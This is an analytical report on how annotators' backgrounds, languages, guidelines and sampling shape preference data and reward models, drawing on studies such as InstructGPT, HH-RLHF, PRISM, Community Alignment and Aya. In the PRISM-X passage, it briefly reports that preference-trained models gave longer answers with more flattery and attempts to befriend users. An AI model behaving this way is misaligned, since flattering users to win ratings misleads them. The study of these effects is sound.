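Zhang and colleagues found low consistency for most languages in all five reward models they tested. A Skywork model built on Qwen 3 was most consistent when the questions were in Chinese. Two GRM models, built on Llama and Gemma, were biased towards English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that consistency follows the main language of the pretraining corpus, which they take to be Chinese for Qwen and English for Llama and Gemma.

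This is a hypothesis, and their experiment can't confirm it because the Skywork and GRM models also come from different teams and differ in their preference data and training methods. The premise about Qwen is doubtful too, since Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 3's training data has about three times as much English as Chinese. Perhaps a substantial Chinese share is enough, but then it is unclear why the larger English share didn't make the model more consistent in English.

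The problem with the measure is that a reward model should often give a lower score to an answer that isn't in the language of the question. Someone who asks a question in Arabic has good reason to be dissatisfied with an answer in Thai. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch lowers scores because reward models normally learn from questions and answers in the same language. A fairer test would translate the question along with the answers and check whether the reward model still prefers the same answer.

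A proper test of the hypothesis would start from base models that differ only in their language mix, like those Foroutan and colleagues trained. Researchers could train a reward model from each one, using the same preference pairs and settings, and see whether the reward models' consistency changes with the share of each language. A test that needs less compute could compare reward models built on Llama 3.1 and on a variant with continual pretraining on Japanese text. If the two reward models ranked freedom and love differently in Japanese, the extra pretraining would be the likely cause, because the preference data would be identical. Researchers would also need Japanese speakers' answers to the same question to tell whether the change had brought the reward model closer to those speakers' values.

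## The annotators behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper describing the people who had judged answers for them. OpenAI's paper covers InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's covers HH-RLHF, its helpfulness and harmlessness data. Most of OpenAI's annotators seem to have come from outside the West, while Anthropic relied mainly on workers in the United States. Both groups judged mostly English text for an American company.

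### OpenAI's contractors

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons to save money, so all the pairs from a prompt could reflect one person's taste.

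Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
| Age | Under 25: 26.3%; 25 to 34: 47.4%; 35 to 64: 26.3% |
| Highest education | High school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8% |

The nationality percentages are consistent with only 18 answers, which would mean four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. About half the team didn't respond. Nearly nine in ten of those who did had a degree, so the Bangladeshis among them may not have shared the views of most Bangladeshis.

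The InstructGPT paper describes its contractors as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, yet Filipinos and Americans add up to only 39%. In a separate ethnicity question, 52.6% chose "Southeast Asian". This figure probably includes Bangladeshi contractors, because the published list has no South Asian option. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their alignment methods, reports 52.6% as the share of annotators based in Southeast Asia, although the question wasn't about where they lived.

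A company's annotators can evidently change a great deal between projects. The 21 OpenAI annotators who responded to the survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American than those surveyed for InstructGPT.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited annotators through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States, held the site's "Masters" qualification and produced about 80% of the data. About 30 selected workers, roughly half from each site, regularly received the most important tasks.

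Anthropic also tried international workers on Mechanical Turk. Their data seemed considerably worse in spot checks, though the researchers did not study this systematically. The researchers selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing and the variety of their conversations with the model, not for how they judged its answers. This could easily exclude people whose English is less polished, even if they judge answers well.

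Anthropic surveyed these workers anonymously about their demographics. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a paper from a related Anthropic project, compares 324 American crowd workers with the US Census. White people were slightly overrepresented, at 79% compared with 75.8% of the population. People with at least a college degree were far more overrepresented, at 66% compared with 32.9%. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks on the model.

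Anthropic largely let the HH-RLHF workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it gave them written instructions and discussed difficult cases in a chat channel. In ordinary conversations, workers picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the harmlessness tests, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of strict checks. On about 320 examples, the workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

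One of the resulting models, asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, said it had no opinion and then described US law and American public opinion, though the user hadn't mentioned a country. Bai and colleagues think this focus on the United States probably came from US-based workers training the model in English. That is plausible, but a base model trained mostly on English text could have assumed an American user even without the annotators' influence.

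### Four influences on a choice

Preferences differ between countries, but an annotator's background is only one influence on the data. The language of the text, the written guidelines and how the company selected its annotators also affect it. The annotators' nationalities are therefore not enough to conclude that InstructGPT learned Filipino and Bangladeshi values or that Anthropic's models learned American ones. For example, a contractor in Dhaka might tell a friend who doesn't want to take over his father's shop to speak to an uncle first, but prefer a different answer to the son's question earlier in this report when applying the company's guidelines.

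The annotator reads the question in English, as she does nearly everything else in the job. A language classifier identified about 96% of OpenAI's instructions as English, and Ouyang and colleagues estimate that the true share may be 99% or more. She has to infer what the user wants, and an English question about a job in another city may suggest an American user. She may therefore prefer the answer that advises speaking plainly, even though she would have rejected it in Bengali. For simple instructions in languages they didn't speak, contractors sometimes used a translation service.

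The questions came mostly from OpenAI's customers, so contractors mostly compared answers on topics these customers raised. For much of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

OpenAI's written guidelines could also change her choice. During training, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed this order and suggested that they settle close cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Someone imagining a customer assistant may well prefer polite, neutral advice to the kind an aunt would give. But guidelines can also counter American assumptions. OpenAI told annotators that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" isn't necessarily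 the American one.

Some evidence suggests that instructions to annotators affect the model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, OpenAI's instructions helped produce a habit unrelated to the contractors' nationalities.

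The contractor in Dhaka had to pass a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared both with its own researchers' labels. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many areas but couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6, but the final choice was subjective.

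Selecting annotators by a minimum agreement score can turn a modest difference between groups into a large one. Suppose candidates from one country agree with the researchers on 80% of rankings and those from another on 70%. On a test of 100 rankings with a pass mark of 75, about 91% of the first group will pass but only 16% of the second. With equal numbers of applicants, the first group will make up about 85% of those who pass. If people in the second group also differ among themselves, those who pass will tend to be the ones who think most like the researchers, so a team can include many nationalities and still share much of the company's taste.

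OpenAI's results suggest that the screening test didn't make its team unusually uniform. The company hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test. These unscreened contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors, and the two groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about equally often. In another experiment, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they hadn't been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for contractors whose data they had been trained on.

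These comparisons are weak evidence about values, because few of the prompts concerned them. Only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement, and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. People who agree on which summary is better may still disagree on moral questions, such as a son's duties to his father.

Researchers could separate the influences by having the same people judge the same answers in English and in Bengali, or under two sets of guidelines. They could also compare the rankings of candidates who passed the test with those of candidates who failed. OpenAI had the data for the last comparison, since every candidate ranked answers during the test.

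### How much the guidelines leave open

Even detailed guidelines don't settle every case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much guidelines leave to the annotator. They took 21 principles from another project, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "respect non-Western views", and applied them to the test portions of two datasets of human judgements, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. For every pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which one better followed each principle, or that neither did.

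Buyl and colleagues speak of a conflict when two principles favour different answers, which happened in 15% to 20% of pairs. The annotator's choice then shows which principle counted for more. From many such choices, the researchers gave each principle a weight w so that

P(annotator sides with principle a over principle b) = σ(w_a − w_b)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, with principles in place of answers. A principle weighted one point higher than another wins about 73% of their conflicts. In HH-RLHF, the annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won every time. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

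Buyl and colleagues say there is a consensus when at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. HH-RLHF's annotators went against the consensus 28.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the general preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. Calling such choices arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do, is too strong, because a single principle can form a "consensus" if the other 20 favour neither answer. Anthropic's workers also didn't have this list of principles, and GPT-4o decided what each one required. Some of the choices may be careless, but others may be reasonable disagreements with GPT-4o. The workers disagreed with the Anthropic researchers who had hired them even more often, about 37% of the time.

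### When the annotator is a model

Since 2022, models have taken over many of these judgements. UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers, was an early and influential example. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method, a model chooses the answer that better fits a written list of principles. According to Anthropic's description, which Buyl and colleagues quote, the model considers one principle at a time, so the list doesn't determine which principle takes priority when two conflict. Anthropic still has a constitution in 2026, and it reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model generally endorses it.

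When a model replaces human annotators as the judge, English is likely to dominate both its pretraining corpus and the later training it received from people and other models. The annotation guidelines become a prompt or a list of principles, usually in English too. The model can read the son's question as easily in Bengali as in English and still judge both versions by principles that no Bengali speaker helped to write. Developers also continue to select for agreement if they choose the model by how well its judgments match human labels.

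The main change is that a single model can replace a team of annotators. OpenAI's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, so their leanings partly cancelled out. A model that favours plain speaking can do so in every pair where the question arises. Such pairs may be few, since most pairs in both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF have a small value gap.

Buyl and colleagues also compared how people and models rank the 21 principles. Of three language models that newer ones have since replaced, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put roughly 35% to 37% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to HH-RLHF's annotators, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the annotators' choices reversed fewer pairs, 14.3% and 20.5%.

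The three chatbots mostly ranked respect for non-Western views near the top, alongside democracy and human rights. One of the two reward models, built on Mistral, gave it far less weight than the annotators had. Replacing American crowd workers with a chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily reduce regard for non-Western views. But GPT-4o classified which answers showed that respect, and it can classify an answer as respectful even if the answer doesn't match what people in Dhaka think.

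### What developers disclose now

In early 2022, publishing such surveys was not unusual. Google's 2022 paper on its chatbot LaMDA included the annotators' demographics and acknowledged that they might not fully reflect the chatbot's users. OpenAI later disclosed less, and *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic writes that workers on partner platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it expects these platforms to provide fair pay and safe conditions wherever the workers are. The passage doesn't name any countries or languages. The newer system card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers, less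 than a page long.

People therefore still make at least some of the judgements behind Anthropic's models. But the passage doesn't specify where they live, or whether the person who compared two Hindi answers could read Hindi.

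## PRISM and Community Alignment: preferences collected across countries

Researchers need to know who made each judgement to learn whether an annotator's background affects it. OpenAI and Anthropic published only summary figures about their early annotators. Two later datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link each judgement to an individual annotator and to details such as that person's age, gender and country.

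### PRISM: 75 countries, one language

Bhatia and colleagues took their test questions from PRISM. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere the researchers ran 33 national studies with quotas, because Prolific's many European and North American workers would otherwise have taken most of the places.

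PRISM required all participants to speak English, and only about 1% of its comparisons are in another language. Its data can therefore show how English-speaking Mexicans with Prolific accounts judge English answers, but not how Mexicans judge answers in Spanish. The sample also contains too many White, Western and educated people to represent the world's population.

Each participant filled in a survey and then held six conversations with chatbots. In two they could talk about anything, in two they had to raise something that reflected their values, and in two they had to raise something on which people in their community or country disagree. They wrote an opening prompt, received answers from up to four of 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 without showing participants the number. The conversation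 then continued with the model they had rated highest. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants got no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

The topics people raised varied somewhat with their backgrounds. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested whether traits such as gender, age, religion and region of birth predicted the topic of a prompt. About 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But most groups of similar prompts came from people at least as varied as a random draw would produce.

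The ranking of the models also changed with the participants. Among Americans, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot. The ranking depended on the topic too, since some models did well on controversial subjects and badly on everyday ones.

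PRISM's design makes these influences hard to separate because participants wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same answers. The closest it comes to a direct comparison is a group of prompts asking whether God exists, written by seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Their preferences still differed from person to person, so the choice of question can't explain all the disagreement in PRISM.

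### Four answers with the same outlook

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators may not reveal what people value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, trace the problem to the answers that annotators compare, which language models write. If models favor the same values by default, several answers drawn independently will nearly all reflect those values. The annotator then picks the best-written one, and the dataset records a preference about style. No training method can recover from this data the preferences that annotators had no chance to express.

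The table shows how 100 hypothetical annotators might vote on two sets of four answers about the son who doesn't want his father's shop. Fifty think he should speak plainly, and 50 think he should involve the family.

| Invented votes | Prefer plain speaking | Prefer involving the family |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-identical answers** | | |
| Tell him tonight, in two sentences | 10 | 10 |
| Tell him tonight, in numbered steps | 15 | 15 |
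| Tell him tonight, after some kind words | 20 | 20 |
| Tell him tonight, with a draft message | 5 | 5 |
| **Distinct answers** | | |
| Tell him tonight | 35 | 5 |
| Speak to an uncle first | 5 | 25 |
| Run the shop for a year, then leave | 5 | 15 |
| Write him a letter | 5 | 5 |

When the answers are nearly identical, both groups vote the same way, and a model trained on their votes learns to begin with kind words. A researcher might even conclude that the annotators' backgrounds made no difference, although the same people disagree sharply when the answers are distinct. Bhatia and colleagues found the same problem, a small value gap between the answers, in most ordinary preference pairs.

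### What 15,000 people and 21 models chose

To check whether models lean the same way, Zhang, Milli and colleagues commissioned a survey of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov made each sample nationally representative. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for help with public speaking or with talking to one's mother. Professional translators translated nearly all the prompts into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, though half the Indian participants chose to read them in English.

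Each prompt came with four short answers. Two took opposite sides on a question of values, one took a middle position, and the fourth was Llama 3.3's default answer. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. Choosing the traditional or survival answer scored 0, the middle answer 0.5, and the secular-rational or self-expression answer 1. Each person's score was the average of their choices.

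In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely around it. By contrast, all 21 models' English answers fell almost exclusively on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. Indian participants also centred on the balanced position, so a small shift in this direction would bring the models closer to their preferences, but a large one would go too far.

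The difference in spread between people and models is less clear than it looks. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven each if they were evenly divided. People who picked at random among the three scored answers would average 0.5, but their individual averages over seven prompts would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some of the spread between people would appear even if nobody had a preference. A model's score varies less because it averages over all the relevant prompts. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so it may miss some satisfaction with what models already offer. However, noise can't explain why all the models fall on the same side, and the argument depends on that result.

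### Negatively correlated sampling

If each answer independently has a probability q of expressing traditional values, the chance that at least one of four does so is

1 − (1 − q)⁴

Across models, only 15% of four-answer sets drawn in the usual way included a traditional answer, which corresponds to a q of about 4%. At that rate, an annotator would have to read 22 or 23 answers for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

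Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead use *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, even though the request doesn't mention religion or security.

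They then tested whether models could learn from such answers. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and prepared three sets of answers: PRISM's original ones, sampled independently from 21 models; ordinary samples from Llama 3.3; and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3, which was asked for variety. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always prefers one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one. The researchers trained two Llama models on its choices with SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those from before training. With ordinary samples, the trained models won about half the time, as if they had learned nothing. With negatively correlated samples, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. These samples were also more useful for training than PRISM's answers from 21 models.

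This shows that a strong and perfectly consistent preference becomes learnable, but not how well a model would learn the weaker, less consistent preferences of real annotators. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, which could have inflated the scores, although training on ordinary samples had the same advantage and still failed. The variety is also limited to what Llama generates, so if it never generates an answer that suggests sending the son to his uncle, annotators still can't choose that option.

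### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this method to build Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, with 66% in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default Llama answer. They explained 44% of their choices in their own words. The typical annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so the dataset provides more evidence about each person's preferences.

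In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how much people disagree about the same four answers. CARE had too few native judges per language to show this, and PRISM has only one annotator per prompt.

Community Alignment covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or the Arab world. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but a data-labeling company recruited them, and they may differ from their countries' populations in other ways.

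### How much demographics explain

In the YouGov survey, scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, and most disagreement was within countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were everyday and unpolitical. The World Values Survey, where these dimensions do separate countries, includes questions about the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, and people in different countries may disagree on such questions even if they want the same everyday advice.

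In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic traits predict individual judgements. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated how offensive, polite, intimate, safe or positive a text was. They trained a Llama 3 model, built like a reward model, to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary number identifying the annotator.

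For annotators who had appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number did not improve them further. For new annotators, demographics hardly helped. The small gain for known annotators came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Black woman in her early forties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about the groups she belongs to.

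All these annotators were in the United States, so the result isn't evidence about differences between countries. It also may not hold for every dataset. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics helped but annotators' ID numbers didn't.

Groups can also differ in their preferences even when demographics are poor predictors of what an individual prefers. If 70% of one group and 55% of another want the son to speak plainly, the best guess for anyone in either group is that they prefer plain speaking, so knowing someone's group doesn't make the guess more accurate. But a developer who drew all the annotators from the first group instead of the second would still raise the share who favor plain speaking by 15 percentage points.

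Information more directly related to a rater's judgement seems to be more useful for explaining their ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that short descriptions of a rater's values carry more information about their ratings than demographics do. Grouping raters by these descriptions also explained more of the variation in ratings than grouping them by the most predictive demographic traits.

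Two studies seem to disagree about the importance of country. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) attributes between 4.2% and 6.1% of the variation in people's views of emotional support from AI to their country, and concludes that demographics account for most of the rest. That doesn't follow, because the rest includes every other difference between individuals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' answers with a European survey and finds that the fit differs more between Sweden and Bulgaria than between groups within any single demographic factor. This gap measures how well models match people, not what people prefer. The extremes among many countries will also tend to lie further apart than two genders or a few levels of education.

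If recruiting varied annotators is expensive, a developer might instead ask a model to judge as if it belonged to a given demographic group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open-weight models on three of the tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Without a demographic profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated Americans. Adding a profile moved instruction-tuned models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially in judgements of offensiveness.

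In one example, four men and four women gave an angry comment about abortion laws the same average rating. A large Llama model assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all" when told to answer as a woman, and 12% when told to answer as a man. Only two of the four women had chosen that rating. Eight raters are too few to establish what men and women think, but the example shows that a gender label can greatly change a model's answer even when the men's and women's average ratings are the same.

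### Reward models for single countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to adapt reward models to Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They began with a general reward model, which they call global, and looked for pairs on which a country's participants disagreed with it. They trained mainly on these pairs, because the others teach the model little that it doesn't already know. Each pair also received a weight

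w = min( exp( (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / β ), 1 )

where r is the global model's score, y⁺ is the answer the participant preferred and β controls how quickly the weight falls. If the global model favours plain speaking by 1.39 points and a Mexican participant prefers the indirect answer, the pair gets a weight of 0.25 when β is 1. If the global model's lead is only 0.2, the weight is 0.82. The method therefore learns most from mild disagreements and treats strong ones as probable mistakes or extreme views.

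The table shows how often reward models built on an older OpenAssistant model picked the participants' preferred answer, averaged over the seven countries. Random guessing would give 50% on all pairs.

| Training | All pairs | Pairs where the global model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disagreements, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
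| Disagreements, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Weighted, after tuning | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The tuned version, which also keeps pairs where the global model agreed without much confidence, is only 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training on all the country's pairs. Where a country's participants and the global model disagree, its preferences still match the global model's about 71% of the time. Oh and colleagues don't treat a high score on those pairs as a goal, because it may mean that a model has learned extreme opinions. But a strong disagreement could equally be the clearest sign of a real cultural difference. PRISM can't show which explanation is right, because only one person judged each prompt. If nine of ten Mexicans rejected the same answer, carelessness would be unlikely to explain it.

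With a newer reward model, Tülu 3, no version of the method beat ordinary training by more than about 0.2 points on average. But on a set of opinion poll questions, the method raised the average match with national opinion from 83.0% to 89.7%. That average covers only four countries, because the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel, where ordinary training had done better in the earlier test.

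Oh and colleagues warn that a national average can hide the views of minorities within a country, and that their English data may not reflect preferences in Spanish or Hebrew. A country also needed only a little over 20 respondents to qualify. A "Mexican" reward model of this kind reflects a small group of English speakers who had signed up for online studies.

### What pooling does to a minority

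A varied pool of annotators can still produce a uniform model, depending on how the developer combines their judgements. Suppose 20 people from each of five countries compare the two answers about the father's shop.

| Invented votes | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him plainly | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 54 |
| Speak to an uncle first | 14 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 46 |

If the developer records only the majority verdict, the dataset will list the plain answer as better and leave out the votes of the 46 people who disagreed, including most of those from countries A and B. If similar questions split in similar ways, the reward model will learn to always prefer plain speaking, though nearly half the pool would object each time.

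Training the reward model on all 100 votes preserves the disagreement. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the plain answer a reward lead of only log(54/46), or about 0.16 points. But preference optimization can magnify this lead to odds of about 5 to 1 when β is 0.1.

A separate vote in each country would give people in A and B the indirect answer and everyone else the plain one. This would satisfy 64 of the 100 people instead of 54. The other 36 would still get advice they don't want, including the six in country A who prefer plain speaking. A developer could instead train the chatbot to describe both options, or to ask the son about his family first.

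In a similar exercise with PRISM's ratings, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues let randomly drawn groups of participants pick one model for everybody, then calculated how well it suited others. Groups made up only of American men tended to pick models that suited other Americans less well. Groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the whole population better on average than those picked by representative groups of the same size, but suited people who weren't White less well. No model was the favourite of a majority. Even the most popular one was chosen only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others.

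A follow-up study seems more favourable to pooling. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants about two years later for blind conversations with four versions of a Llama model. When participants chose their favourite opening answer, 31.8% picked a version trained to adapt to their own earlier ratings, 28.5% one trained on everyone's ratings together, 22.0% the original model, and 17.7% a version that only received a description of the user in its prompt. Adapting to the individual thus added little to the benefit, most of which came from training on the pool.

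The two trained versions also gave longer answers, with more flattery and more attempts to befriend the user. Longer answers were more popular, and once the researchers controlled for length, much of the pooled version's advantage disappeared. The version adapted to individuals kept a significant lead over the original model. Pooling evidently works well for tastes that most people share. The experiment is a poor test of whether pooling preserves a minority's values, because the PRISM answers used to train the models seldom differed in the values they expressed.

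## The Aya initiative and the share of cultural content in training data

Annotators who compare answers can choose only among those a model has written. The Aya initiative avoided this limit by asking speakers of many languages to write questions and answers themselves. Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, ran the project for a year, and *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) describes how it worked. The volunteers produced data for supervised fine-tuning, not preference data, so the dataset doesn't show which of two answers they would have chosen.

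### How volunteers wrote and checked the examples

The volunteers worked on a website that offered three tasks. They could write a prompt and an answer from scratch, ideally about their own language, history, literature or region. They could edit existing pairs, which came from other volunteers or from older datasets, some of them machine-translated. They could also rate other people's edits. An example could pass from its writer to an editor and then a reviewer, all of whom spoke the language.

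Contributors earned two points for a new example and up to three for an edit, and the site ranked them by day and by week. Halfway through the project, the organizers added a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings. In the accompanying guidelines, they urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Afterward, edited answers were on average 25% longer than before, and volunteers' own examples were 40% longer. Longer examples also tended to get better ratings, though the correlation was only 0.27.

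The average Japanese answer was 31% shorter than its prompt, while the average Yoruba answer was about 26 times as long. A model trained on such data could learn to give short answers in Japanese and long ones in Yoruba. Li and colleagues found that shorter rationales tended to come with more lenient moral verdicts, so anyone comparing a model's advice in these two languages would have to rule out length as the cause of any difference before attributing it to values.

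The finished Aya Dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

| Origin | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edited versions of volunteers' own examples | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edited examples made from templates | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edited machine translations | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edited examples from xP3, an older multilingual dataset | 2,859 | 1.4% |

About a tenth of this dataset therefore did not start out as "human-written" text. An edit had to change only five characters to count, so some machine translations may be almost unchanged. The dataset also keeps the original of every edited example, so it has at most about 160,000 distinct examples.

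A developer could turn the edits into preference data by treating each edited answer as preferred and the original as rejected. The editors added so much text that a model trained on these pairs would probably learn mostly to write longer answers.

### Who contributed

The site had 2,997 registered users from 119 countries, who covered 134 languages and dialects. India had the most users (346), while Bulgaria and Kuwait had one each. About 68% were men, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. If these users wrote about what a son owes his father, the dataset would contain far more of young men's views than of their fathers'.

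The organizers began with the 101 languages that Google's mT5 model had learned. They classed 42 of these as European, 41 as Asian, 14 as African and 4 as Latin American. But 58.8% of the contributions came from Asia, 27.4% from Africa and only 13.8% from everywhere else. Some languages on the list had too few volunteers to reach the minimum of 50 examples, while others that weren't on it, such as Wolof, had enough to be added.

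Malagasy has the most examples, at 14,597, and Kurdish has the fewest, at 79. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the examples, and Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor. The Zulu examples are native data, but any outlook a model learns from them is one volunteer's. English had the most contributors, at 130, but 95 of them were writing in a second language.

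PRISM and CARE, discussed in earlier sections, also document their contributors. PRISM drew on people from many countries, but almost entirely in English. CARE has native judgements, but it covers only three languages and relied mostly on nine people. Aya covers far more languages than either, though in many of them it relied on about as few people as CARE did. It also accepted anyone fluent who wanted to take part, whereas PRISM used quotas.

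### The Dataset, the Collection and Aya 101

Singh and colleagues also released the *Aya Collection*, which has 513 million examples in 114 languages. The Aya Dataset accounts for only about one in 2,500 of these examples, and the rest came from two automatic methods.

The first method uses templates. For example, if a Yoruba dataset contains news articles labeled by topic, a Yoruba speaker writes the question "What is this article about?" once, and a program combines it with every article to produce thousands of instructions with answers. For the second method, the team machine-translated 19 datasets into 101 languages.

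English makes up 2% of the examples in the Dataset and 3.5% of those in the Collection, compared with the 90% that Singh and colleagues give for Llama 2's instruction data. More of the Collection's content comes from English than the 3.5% suggests, because the translated datasets were originally in English.

Cohere fine-tuned mT5 on both kinds of data to create Aya 101. According to *Aya Model* (2024), the templated data contained 18.9 million examples in 51 languages after filtering, more than 90 times the size of the Aya Dataset. The training mix also included the translated data and an extended version of xP3.

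These counts don't determine how much each source influenced the model, because developers can show a model some examples more often than others. One pass through the Aya Dataset would make up less than 1% of a training run of 25 million examples. If the developers gave it a weight of 10% instead, the model would see each human-written example about 12 times. Even then, nine tenths of the examples in the run would come from other sources, so any values Aya 101 expresses can't simply be attributed to the volunteers.

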